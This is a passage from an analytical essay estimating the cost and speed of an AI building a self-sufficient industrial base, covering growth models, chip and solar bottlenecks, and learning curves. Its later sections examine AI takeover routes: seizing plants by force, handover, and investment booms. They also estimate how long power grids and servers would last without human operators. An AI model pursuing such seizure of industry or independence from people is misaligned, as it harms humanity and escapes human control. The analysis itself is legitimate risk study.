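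All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything. In Binder's example of an economy that also raises people's consumption, running around the clock gives growth of 0.32 a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. An AI with no people to support could reinvest that output instead, but any computing it did for purposes other than growth would slow growth in the same way.

### Construction delays and electricity

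Delays matter more when an economy grows quickly. Equipment that starts work today was paid for earlier, when the economy was smaller and could afford less. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for a single industry. If r is its growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years, then

g = r × e^(−gT)

With r at 0.79, a six-month delay cuts growth to 0.59, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.37. The delay is about half the construction time, because a builder spends the money gradually. For the final figures, Binder uses a delay of six months for buildings (about a year of construction) and one month for equipment.

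Slow construction alone would not prevent fast growth. TSMC takes three and a half to four years to build a fab, so the delay for a fab is nearly two years. If every building in the economy had a two-year delay, Binder's full model would give a growth rate of 0.48 per year before accounting for the higher mining costs, or a doubling time of 1.4 years.

Giving up fossil fuels slows growth more. At the equipment prices projected for 2030, the round-the-clock growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries. At 2023 prices, the solar rate is only 0.37. These rates leave out delays. By the one-industry formula, a six-month delay would lower the solar rate from 0.45 to 0.37 at 2030 prices and from 0.37 to 0.32 at 2023 prices, so the economy would take about two years to double.

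Four hours of storage is also far less than in the reference case's solar design, though batteries have become cheaper since 2023. A solar-powered base could easily take more than two years to double, so the seed calculation below also includes a slow case in which doubling takes three years.

### Starting from today's economy

The existing economy can't grow this fast at first, because too little of its output comes from industries such as construction and machinery. Construction is 4.7% of US output but would be 19.5% in the fastest-growing mix, and machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1%.

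The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change across 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, but must keep people's consumption at today's level. Binder uses the output of utilities to judge the size of the economy, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. Their output doubles in 2.4 years with round-the-clock operation and no delays, and in about four years with realistic delays.

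If the economy also saves only half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Binder's best guess for the first doubling is four to five years. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Reusing the materials in surplus shops and offices would save a few months at most.

Robot numbers rise much faster than energy output and pass 20 million after about four years. The reference case needs only a million, so a country going through this change would have plenty of robots long before it had much more electricity.

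Binder also considers investors who build a separate automated industry and add to it every year. If they spend 13% of the country's output on it, it matches the rest of the economy in about five years. At 0.1%, it takes about twelve. For the United States, 0.1% is about $30 billion a year, half of what TSMC plans to spend in 2026. Cutting the budget by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years, but this assumes that even a very small automated industry grows at the full rate.

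### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar divide the same process into stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. In the first stage, AIs direct human workers through wearable devices, much as in Cotra's example. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work doubles output, better-run companies triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. Together, these multiply output by 12, which they round to ten.

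A tenfold gain looks too high. Multiplying the three factors assumes that they are independent, but a well-run company is more productive partly because its employees work better. The factor of three comes from comparing top companies with average ones, but Binder cites data in which factories near the top of their industry make only about 50% more than average from the same inputs, although the two sources may measure productivity differently. He thinks AI could close about a third of the productivity spread. Former office workers could add a night shift at a factory that closes in the evening, but not at a chip fab, which already runs day and night.

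In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways:

1. US manufacturing adds $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of capital. Dividing one by the other gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AIs could reduce this to a year or less.
2. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper mental labor brings it back to about one.

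The original text of the first calculation gives these sums in billions. The calculation's starting figure of two years is wrong because it leaves out compounding. The correct figure is 1.4 years, or 1.7 if 8% of the capital wears out each year.

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the first method, and they thank Binder for helping to suggest it, so their agreement with his result is not independent support. They are also less sure than "about a year" suggests, since they write "a few years" in one passage of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, but the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

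The note's last stage, nanotechnology, involves very small machines. It depends on new technology that could shorten the doubling time much further.

### A $10 billion seed

With a constant doubling time, the time needed to grow from a seed to a full base is

years = doubling time × log₂(final value / seed value)

A closed base costs 46.5 times as much as a $10 billion seed, so the seed has to double 5.5 times. The table shows how long that takes, along with the results for a smaller and a larger seed.

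| Seed | Doublings needed | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.9 | 10.6 years | 26.6 years |
| $10 billion | 5.5 | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| $100 billion | 2.2 | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |

The price of the closed base affects the growth time less than it affected the full bill. In the fast case, the $10 billion seed takes 5.2 years to grow into the closed base at the low price of $198 billion, and 9.0 years at the high price of $1.8 trillion. The ninefold difference in price therefore adds less than four years, while the slower doubling time adds ten.

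In the fast case, the AI would complete the base at about the time its first processors wore out. In the slow case, it would need at least two more sets of processors, from outside or from an early chip factory of its own. Starting from a seed could save money, but it would leave the AI dependent on chip suppliers for longer.

### Why a small seed might not grow

The table assumes that a $10 billion industry grows as fast as a complete national economy, but Binder's model doesn't show that it would. His US economy has about $34 trillion of capital, including roads and water systems. A $10 billion copy would have about 1/3,400 as much of everything. That works for things like trucks, because the country has millions of them, but the AI can't buy 1/3,400 of a lithography factory, as the earlier example of linked plants showed.

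The model also has no foreign trade, so it implicitly assumes that the United States could use its ordinary methods to make the lithography machines and magnets it imports.

A $10 billion seed couldn't include even one leading-edge fab, so a more realistic plan would separate the parts of the base that can start small from those that can't. Suppose the AI buys all of its chip plants, chip-making tools and 1 GW of data centers at the start, for $182 billion by the central figures, including development work. It then grows the remaining $283 billion of the base from a $10 billion seed.

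| Plan | Paid at the start | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow everything from the seed | $10 billion | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| Buy the chip industry and data centers, grow the rest | $192 billion | 5.8 years | 14.5 years |
| Buy everything | $465 billion | No growth needed | No growth needed |

Growing from a small base then saves 59% of the cost instead of 98%. Even 59% is optimistic, because the remaining plants include chemical works and refineries that also have a minimum size. The times also exclude the initial construction.

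### Whether chips would limit growth

Some readers of Binder's study think advanced chips would be the bottleneck. They doubt that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry every year when its machines take so long to make. Others suggest that only production of leading-edge chips would be hard to scale up, and that factories for older chips could grow much faster.

Posting as djbinder, Binder replies that chip production is a small share of all the capital an economy needs, even if chips are expensive. He adds that an economy could make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. He distinguishes how fast today's economy could change from how fast one already arranged for growth could expand, and his reply is about the second. He says he hasn't investigated chips in detail.

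His tables probably understate how much capital chipmaking needs, because they give each detailed sector the same capital per dollar of output as the broader industry around it. A fab is therefore treated as an average electronics factory. The reference fab makes 240,000 wafers a year, which would sell for $4.8 billion at $20,000 each, so it needs $5.20 of capital per dollar of yearly output. At $30,000 a wafer, it would still need about $3.50. For US manufacturing as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar's figures give $2.10 per dollar of value added, and the figure per dollar of output would be lower.

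Even so, Binder's reply is sound for a large economy. If chip factories make up 10% of its capital but need three times as much as the model assumes, the economy needs 20% more capital. That would cut the growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.5. The reply is much weaker for a small base, because chip plants and tools, including their development, make up $132 billion of the $465 billion cost of a closed base, or 28%.

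How quickly the industry could expand is a separate question from what it would cost. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for ASML's EUV machines. It argues that specialized suppliers would still limit ASML's output if AIs did all the engineering and planning but had no humanoid robots. To double output every 1.2 years from a start of 70 machines a year, ASML would have to build about 1,250 a year after five years. Its output rose by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, so rapid growth is possible for a while, but nobody knows whether its suppliers could sustain it.

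*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, identifies a shortage of skilled people as the bottleneck. They think it will probably keep total computing from chip production below 10³⁶ calculations by 2034, although production could still expand significantly. That limit is far too high to affect the reference case, because 1 GW of servers running at the speeds Binder uses would need more than 12 million years to do that many calculations. A shortage of people also wouldn't slow an industry whose AIs and robots could do all the work.

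### Work that AI can't yet do

Binder's growth rates apply only once AIs and robots can do every job involved in production, and he says current AI is not close to this. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables record how much equipment each industry uses, not whether a robot can operate it.

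Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest. In their model of economic growth, tasks depend on each other, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. If automation stops spreading to new tasks, productivity growth in the model falls sharply, even though the machines already in use keep improving.

Binder answers that production could still grow a lot with a few such tasks left. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years, which he thinks is probably long enough to automate the last tasks.

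This is a reasonable answer for a country if its people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to where the work is. It doesn't help an AI that has no people. For instance, if its robots can't repair the vacuum pumps that every fab needs, it has no freed workers to repair them, and chip production stops when the spares run out.

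## Whether much better engineering could cut the cost

The cost estimates so far assume that an AI builds with today's methods. A much better engineer might find cheaper methods, but intelligence would reduce some costs more than others. The table divides the cost of three plants into six parts. The size of each part is a rough judgment.

| Part of the cost | Chip fab | Solar plant | Robot factory | Could intelligence alone cut it? |
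|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Small | Large | Medium | Partly, by using thinner or cheaper ones |
| Energy | Small | Small | Small | Not by much |
| Skilled labor | Medium | Medium | Medium | Mostly, if robots can do the work |
| Design and know-how | Large | Small | Medium | Mostly, apart from the tests |
| Delay | Large | Small | Medium | Partly |
| Scarcity | Large | Small | Medium | Only by finding a substitute |

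Better engineering could save little on energy. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the reference fab's electricity costs about $64 million a year, or 1.3% of what its wafers would sell for. Metal production uses far more energy, but Binder notes that the best iron and aluminum plants already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum, a ratio that has barely changed in decades.

Delay costs more for an AI trying to expand quickly than for an ordinary company. A builder who spends $25 billion on a fab over four years has the money tied up for two years on average. At a 10% return, that costs about $5 billion. In an industrial base that could otherwise double every 1.2 years, the same money would have grown to $79 billion, so the delay costs about $54 billion.

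Scarcity is the extra a buyer pays because few companies can make something, such as the supplier's margin on a lithography machine.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general formula is

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the learning rate, the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling. A tenfold cut needs log 10 / −log(1 − r) doublings, or about ten at Wright's 20%.

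Solar panels have one of the best records for falling costs. ITRPV (2026), a yearly roadmap from the solar industry, finds a learning rate of 26% from 1976 to 2025, though Our World in Data gives 20.2%. For lithium-ion batteries, *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* finds 20%.

Estimates for chips vary much more. The February 2026 revision of *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate at around 22%. An earlier version found only 3.4% for one company making one generation of chips, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). The newer figure includes what chipmakers learn from each other through shared customers and suppliers, and is much smaller without it. An AI cut off from human chipmakers would have only its own production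 to learn from.

| Product | Cut per doubling | Doublings for a tenfold cut | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, higher estimate | 26% | 7.6 | 200 times |
| Solar panels, lower estimate | 20.2% | 10.2 | 1,200 times |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 10.3 | 1,300 times |
| Chips, 2026 estimate | 22% | 9.3 | 620 times |
| Chips, 2024 estimate | 3.4% | 67 | 10²⁰ times |

The savings depend on how many units already exist. Companies had shipped 3,178 GW of solar panels by the end of 2025. The 18 GW in the reference case would add 0.6% to that total and, at the 26% rate, lower the price by only a quarter of one percent.

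Robots have much more room to get cheaper. Forethought estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total. Starting from 100,000, making a million more would double the total about 3.5 times. If each doubling cut the cost per robot by 20%, the last robot would cost 46% as much as the first, and the average would be 60%. The million robots would then cost $18 billion instead of $30 billion, provided the $30,000 starting price doesn't already reflect some of these savings.

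### Why the curves can mislead

Most published curves track prices, because companies keep their costs secret, as SemiWiki points out. Battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. But BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes part of the latest drop to overcapacity and intense competition, which wouldn't help an AI building for itself.

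The early figure of 20% may also be too optimistic as a general rule. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) attributes it to sample bias. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the experience curve applies only to products already on the market. Before that, costs can rise during development.

The cause of the savings is also unclear. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's rule did best, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year did nearly as well. Output usually grows exponentially, so the two rules give almost the same forecasts. If the savings come from building more, an AI could speed them up by building faster, but if they come from research, it might get them without building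 much.

The cost of materials falls more slowly than the cost of working them. Wright's raw material costs fell by only about 5% per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), although they may already have been close to a minimum. At that rate, a tenfold cut would take 45 doublings. Solar panels now face a similar problem. PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* attributes recent module price increases largely to the costs of silver, polysilicon, glass, aluminum, water and energy.

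A cheaper component also doesn't make the whole plant proportionally cheaper. At the world price of $0.09 per watt, panels are only about 8% of the reference case's solar plant cost of $1,065 per kilowatt. Chips became cheaper for decades while fabs became more expensive, so the learning rate for chips can't be used to estimate the price of a fab.

### Solar panels that last one year

Solar power is the best-developed case for a large saving, because Binder has designed a system starting from its materials. He measures the system by its **payback time**, which is how long it must run to produce as much as it took to build.

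In an all-electric economy with today's solar panels, Binder finds that power generation takes 1.6 years to pay back. Machine tools take 29 days, and iron and steel take 19. A sector can't grow faster than 1 divided by its payback time, so power generation limits growth to 0.64 a year. Across all sectors together, the limit is 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. (This is slightly faster than the solar rates in the previous section, probably because Binder here leaves out buildings and equipment that only serve human workers.)

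Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels have to last only one year, because in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself. They are a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square meter, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. The film's two light-absorbing layers are each half a micrometer thick. A machine unrolls the film on the ground and staples it down.

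A square meter of film takes 4.1 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 40 watts on average. A watt is one joule per second, so the film generates as much energy as it took to make in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours. Recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system takes longer. The table shows a version of the system that sends power 1,000 kilometers and stores some of it overnight in iron-air batteries, which turn iron into rust and back.

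| Part | Energy to make, per watt delivered | Time to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and towers | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| **Total** | **0.90 MJ** | **10.4 days** |

Putting the panels next to the factories cuts the total to 4.3 days, so an AI could save more than half the energy by choosing a good site.

These figures leave out the factories that make the film, cables and batteries. In a fast-growing system most factories are new, so each has made few products over which to spread the energy that went into building it. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates give

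10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term covers the energy used directly, and the second covers the factories. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. The time needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month with other layouts and with up to 12 days of transport delay at every step. Binder also repeated the calculation using as much factory equipment as today's industries need and got 32 days, so the result doesn't depend on unusually light factories.

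But a short energy payback doesn't make the system cheap. At 0.90 MJ per watt, a kilowatt of capacity takes 250 kilowatt-hours to make, worth about $18. In the reference case, a kilowatt of firm solar power costs about $8,800. Energy is clearly a small part of what solar plants cost, and Binder doesn't estimate his design's cost in dollars.

Even a base that wasn't growing could use the film. Replacing the system every year would take 10.4 days of its energy output, or 2.8% of the year's total. The share is 4% for an ordinary panel that lasts 25 years and takes a year to generate the energy used to make it. To supply 3 GW, robots would have to lay about 100 square kilometers of film, weighing 10,000 tonnes, every year.

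### What still has to work

Nobody has built this system. Its panels would use tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers that capture different colors. Both layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb light well even when very thin. Such cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for the finished film. ITRPV forecasts that tandem panels will enter mass production around 2027, but those are based on silicon, so they won't show whether the all-perovskite version works at scale.

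The batteries are unproven too. Their catalyst has been tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 in a year. Binder says a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%, so a catalyst failure would be less serious than a failure of the panels. He also used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the system and to estimate the size of its 36 kinds of plant. People who build such plants need to check those estimates.

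The design also needs a lot of chips, because its converters contain 4 grams of silicon switching devices per square meter of film. For 3 GW, that comes to about 400 tonnes a year, more than the 300 tonnes of chip-grade silicon that the reference fabs use. Some of that weight may be packaging, and an older type of fab could make these devices. Still, the AI would need another chip industry to run its solar panels, unless it built converters that lasted longer than the film.

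Binder warns that robots and chips need longer supply chains than power does, and that their production might grow more slowly. Free energy wouldn't remove that constraint. In the version of his model that still uses fossil fuels, making all energy free cuts the doubling time only from 7.2 months to 5.5, at which point the growth of machine tools and steel limits the economy.

### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

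Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to take about a year to double at first, then to double faster and faster, because an industry can grow twice as fast if its robots cost half as much to make. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost of making one halves.

The range of one to five doublings of output to halve costs comes from other industries, because no trustworthy data for robots was found. It corresponds to learning rates (the fall in cost with each doubling) of 50% down to 13%. Data from Nagy and colleagues show that costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is 3, but it counts doublings of research spending, so it isn't directly comparable.

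If the first doubling takes a year and nothing improves, a thousandfold increase in robots takes ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings of the robot population, the increase takes 5.8 years. It takes 4.4 years if the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and 2.0 years if it doubles after every one. But the factories and machines that make the robots would have to get cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a worse learning curve could slow the rest, and fabs are an obvious candidate.

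They also extend the trend to the largest number of robots the Earth could power. At 100 watts each, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as in 2025. By then the doubling time would be a few days with slow learning and less than a second with fast learning. No machine that has to move materials around could copy itself in under a second, so the trend must slow at some point.

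### Nanotechnology

Very small machines might copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their size and can take in materials more quickly. Forethought's note bases its estimate of the maximum copying speed on animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day, and rats in about six weeks, so the note suggests that machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

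This is weak evidence about industry. A laboratory fruit fly eats sugar and yeast that someone else made, so it is far from closure. Algae are a better comparison, since they can double within hours on sunlight, air, water and minerals. But as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

Nanotechnology that did those things would still need storage and transmission, which take most of the energy in Binder's design. If it could do all its work on the spot, Binder can't rule out an energy system that doubles in several days. Nobody knows what it would cost to develop such machines, so we can't lower the estimate to account for them. If an AI did invent them, most of the other prices might no longer matter.

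### Why better ideas still need time

A better engineer might need fewer experiments, but each one could take just as long. If each wafer takes three months and the AI waits for each result before making the next change, twenty changes would take five years. The AI could save time by running many tests at once, or by testing a few steps without finishing the wafer, but some faults appear only in finished chips.

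*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chipmakers' yields improve because of deliberate work, not simply because they make more chips. This favors an AI, which could analyze every defect. However, some of what a company learns applies only at the site where it developed the process, so it loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. An AI with complete records might lose less, but it would still have to tune each new fab.

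A newcomer seems unlikely to work everything out alone. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. An AI might already have much of that technology as documents and designs, which would put it ahead of most countries.

Some production problems remain unsolved despite much effort, even when the product is as simple as titanium. Binder notes that producers still use the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. A better process may be possible, but engineers haven't found one in decades of work.

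### What AI has done for hardware so far

The measured gains are mostly modest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In the reference case, the same 0.7% gain would be worth about $350 million of data center. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%, and simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

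For process control, a useful comparison is an experiment that the toolmaker Lam Research published in *Nature* in 2023. Engineers and algorithms competed to develop a simulated etching process as cheaply as possible. The algorithms usually lost when they worked alone. When an engineer did the early work and an algorithm finished it, the cost was about half that of the best engineer working alone. A real process might not give the same result.

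In materials discovery, Microsoft reported in January 2025 that MatterGen had designed a compound with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and that researchers made it and measured 169. An MIT doctoral student made a much larger claim in a 2024 paper, that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

None of these results comes close to cutting the cost of a plant tenfold. But AI has improved a lot since then, so newer systems may well do better.

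### Power, factories and fabs

The table applies these savings to the partly closed base, which costs $303 billion by the central estimate. The engineering column is an optimistic case, not a forecast.

| Item | Today's methods | Better engineering | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power with diesel backup | $29 billion | $5 billion | Solar costs a tenth as much |
| One million robots | $30 billion | $18 billion | A 20% learning rate |
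| Developing chip tools and learning the process | $40 billion | $8 billion | The AI avoids four-fifths of the cost |
| Chip plants and toolmaking plants | $84 billion | $84 billion | No saving |
| **Total** | **$183 billion** | **$115 billion** | |

With smaller stocks and spares, the whole base would cost about $228 billion, a quarter less than before.

**Power** could get much cheaper. Binder's design doesn't depend on new physics, and an AI could test it on a small field. But it would take up to a year to find out whether the film lasts a year. Even a tenfold saving on solar power would cut the total cost by less than a tenth.

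**Factories** should also get cheaper as robots build more of them. The largest saving might come from eliminating the need for some plants entirely. If an AI redesigned its machines to avoid a rare material, it wouldn't need the refinery for that material or the equipment to build the refinery. This could matter most for a closed base, where the central guess is that the plants without individual prices cost $140 billion in total.

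**Fabs** would be the hardest part to make cheaper. An intelligent AI could save much of the development cost, but it would still need clean rooms and thousands of precise machines. Simpler methods, such as drawing the chip patterns with electron beams, would be far slower. If the AI somehow halved the cost of the chip and toolmaking plants, it would save another $42 billion, more than the savings from cheaper solar power and robots combined.

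## Building new industry compared with taking over what exists

An AI could avoid most of these costs if it got control of plants that other people had paid for. There are three ways this might happen:

- **Force.** The AI takes control of existing plants against their owners' will.
- **Handover.** Owners let AIs run more and more of their plants because automation is profitable.
- **Investment boom.** Investors and governments build automated industry for their own reasons, and AIs control it later.

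| Route | Who pays for the plants | What the AI still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Building alone | The AI | Money, suppliers and years of construction |
| Force | The old owners, who have already paid | Workers, know-how and new supplies |
| Handover | The owners | The owners' consent, and workers for jobs that aren't worth automating |
| Investment boom | Investors and governments | Control of the new plants, which the investors have at first |

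### Starting with what people have built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expect it to start with existing machines. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it could use today's robots to build better robot factories, or today's DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. It would continue until it no longer needed human industry. They add that people built a technological civilization from nothing, so a smarter builder that starts with factories shouldn't find that especially hard.

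Human history shows that growth from a small start is possible, but it gives little indication of how fast an AI could do it. People took many thousands of years, and they didn't need a chip factory to reproduce.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, because they could outnumber them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that developing the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers used to develop it could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year. By his estimate, that many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and might eventually number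 in the billions.

Running 300 million copies at once would take 12 GW of data centers at the server speeds Binder uses, which would cost about $600 billion at the central price. An AI alone couldn't pay that, but in Karnofsky's main scenario it doesn't have to, because people find it profitable to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful.

Even 300 million copies of an AI running on servers couldn't maintain a power plant without robots or people. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argues that an AI would need robotic industry that runs without people before it could do without them. He thinks chip fabs would be the hardest part, and that people could see the industry being built. This visibility wouldn't be a problem in a handover or an investment boom, since companies would announce the new factories themselves.

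### Whether owners would automate everything

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs can do the work. The industry doesn't sell a heavily regulated consumer product, and AI companies could take over work from suppliers that automated too slowly.

Lee is less sure that automating a fab would be very profitable. He thinks fabs have already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining staff might save only their wages. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make.

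The reference case's prices support both of them. The reference fab's wafers would sell for $4.8 billion a year. If the fab employed 2,100 people at $150,000 each, replacing them all would save $315 million a year, or 7% of sales. But a shortage of skilled installers delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab by a year. If robots could prevent a delay like that, the reference fab would start earning a year sooner. At TSMC's margin, a year's gross profit is $3.2 billion, about ten times the yearly saving on wages.

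Collier, the moderator, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate the many small suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest.

If the industry behind today's AI needs 30 million people, Lee's percentages would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million of them in their jobs. Replacing them with the slow robots described earlier, which work half the time, would take about 400,000 to 2 million robots and cost $12 billion to $62 billion. The price is modest, but owners would have left some of these jobs to people because they were too hard for robots, and others because they took only a few hours a week at a distant site, where a robot would stand idle the rest of the time.

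### Binder's investment boom

Binder thinks investors would pour money into automated industry once AI could do people's cognitive work. An automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and wouldn't need workers. Investors would bid up the prices of machines and construction labor, and idle factories would start up again. Factory employment might even rise during the boom.

Binder also thinks governments would find the boom very hard to stop. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. Countries would be strongly tempted to do so, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times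 its rival's output.

Chips weaken this argument because governments that agreed to slow a boom could restrict the supply of EUV machines everywhere, as export controls already do for China. They would have to act early, since a country that already had a large stock of machines and chips could keep building for years.

Most of the industry in a boom would be new. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reusing the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the United States would save little time, because people need the goods that most of these assets produce. Much of what could be spared is housing, which can't serve as factories. An AI that didn't care about people's living standards could reuse more of the assets, including car plants, and take the electricity that homes now use.

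### How long the power would last

The main argument against taking over by force, made by AI Impacts, is that an AI that killed the people who keep everything running might not outlast them for long. AI Impacts adds that better robot hands wouldn't be enough to replace those people, because most people have good hands and still lack their skills. An AI without long-term goals might kill everyone anyway, as some people kill others and then themselves, but it would have less reason to seek power.

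Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* gives an engineer's estimates for North American power plants, in reply to a reader's joke question. At a coal plant, for example, someone has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. The table combines these estimates with figures for diesel generators and small solar grids from National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013).

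| Power source | With no operators | With operators but no new fuel or parts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or about six months at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Days, unless someone also runs the wells and pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |
| Backup diesel | 1–2 days | Until the fuel runs out |
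| Solar with batteries | Days to years | About 13 years, when the batteries wear out |

The grid would probably fail before many of the plants did. In August 2003 a blackout disconnected more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, although people were working to stop it. Una expects that without operators, most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. The estimate dates from when coal supplied half of US electricity, so it probably understates how much power solar panels and batteries would keep supplying today.

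It also assumes that nobody prepares. With some warning, operators could cut off most customers and divide the grid into small independent areas. During the 2003 blackout, one such area in western New York kept nearly 6 GW running, twice what the reference case needs, and operators used it to restart the rest of the grid. Individual plants can restart quickly, though some coal and nuclear plants take more than half a day, according to EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour*. So the AI's main problem would be a lack of workers and fuel.

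### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, who suggested making chips with electron beams, has argued that an AI wouldn't need the grid. He imagines a single AI running on one chip, with a solar panel for power and two robots that it controls. With each chip and panel the robots salvage, the AI could run another copy of itself, and the robots could build more robots from scrap.

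A commenter who had earlier guessed that rebuilding would take at least 300 years replied that generators would break within weeks or months, and that robots and solar equipment also depend on modern supply chains. Byrnes answered that solar panels last about 30 years and that robots can repair each other. Once it was clear that the AI in Byrnes's scenario had its own solar power, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

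Powering the first chips would be easy. In a place as sunny as Las Vegas, one 2.5-kilowatt AI accelerator needs 12.5 kilowatts of solar panels and 43 kilowatt-hours of batteries. The panels from two rooftops and the battery from one electric car could provide that.

The robots are the weak point. If an AI has only two robots and each lasts a year, they have to build working replacements from scrap within that year, and an accident that disabled both would end the project. An AI with thousands of robots would have a much better chance of succeeding.

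### How long the servers would last

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI data centers, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything, half the hardware would fail within about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher.

Robots could handle the repairs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the type of processor in most AI servers. Failures interrupted the job 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and 78% of these interruptions came from hardware. At that rate, the 83,000 servers in 1 GW would have about 190 interruptions a day.

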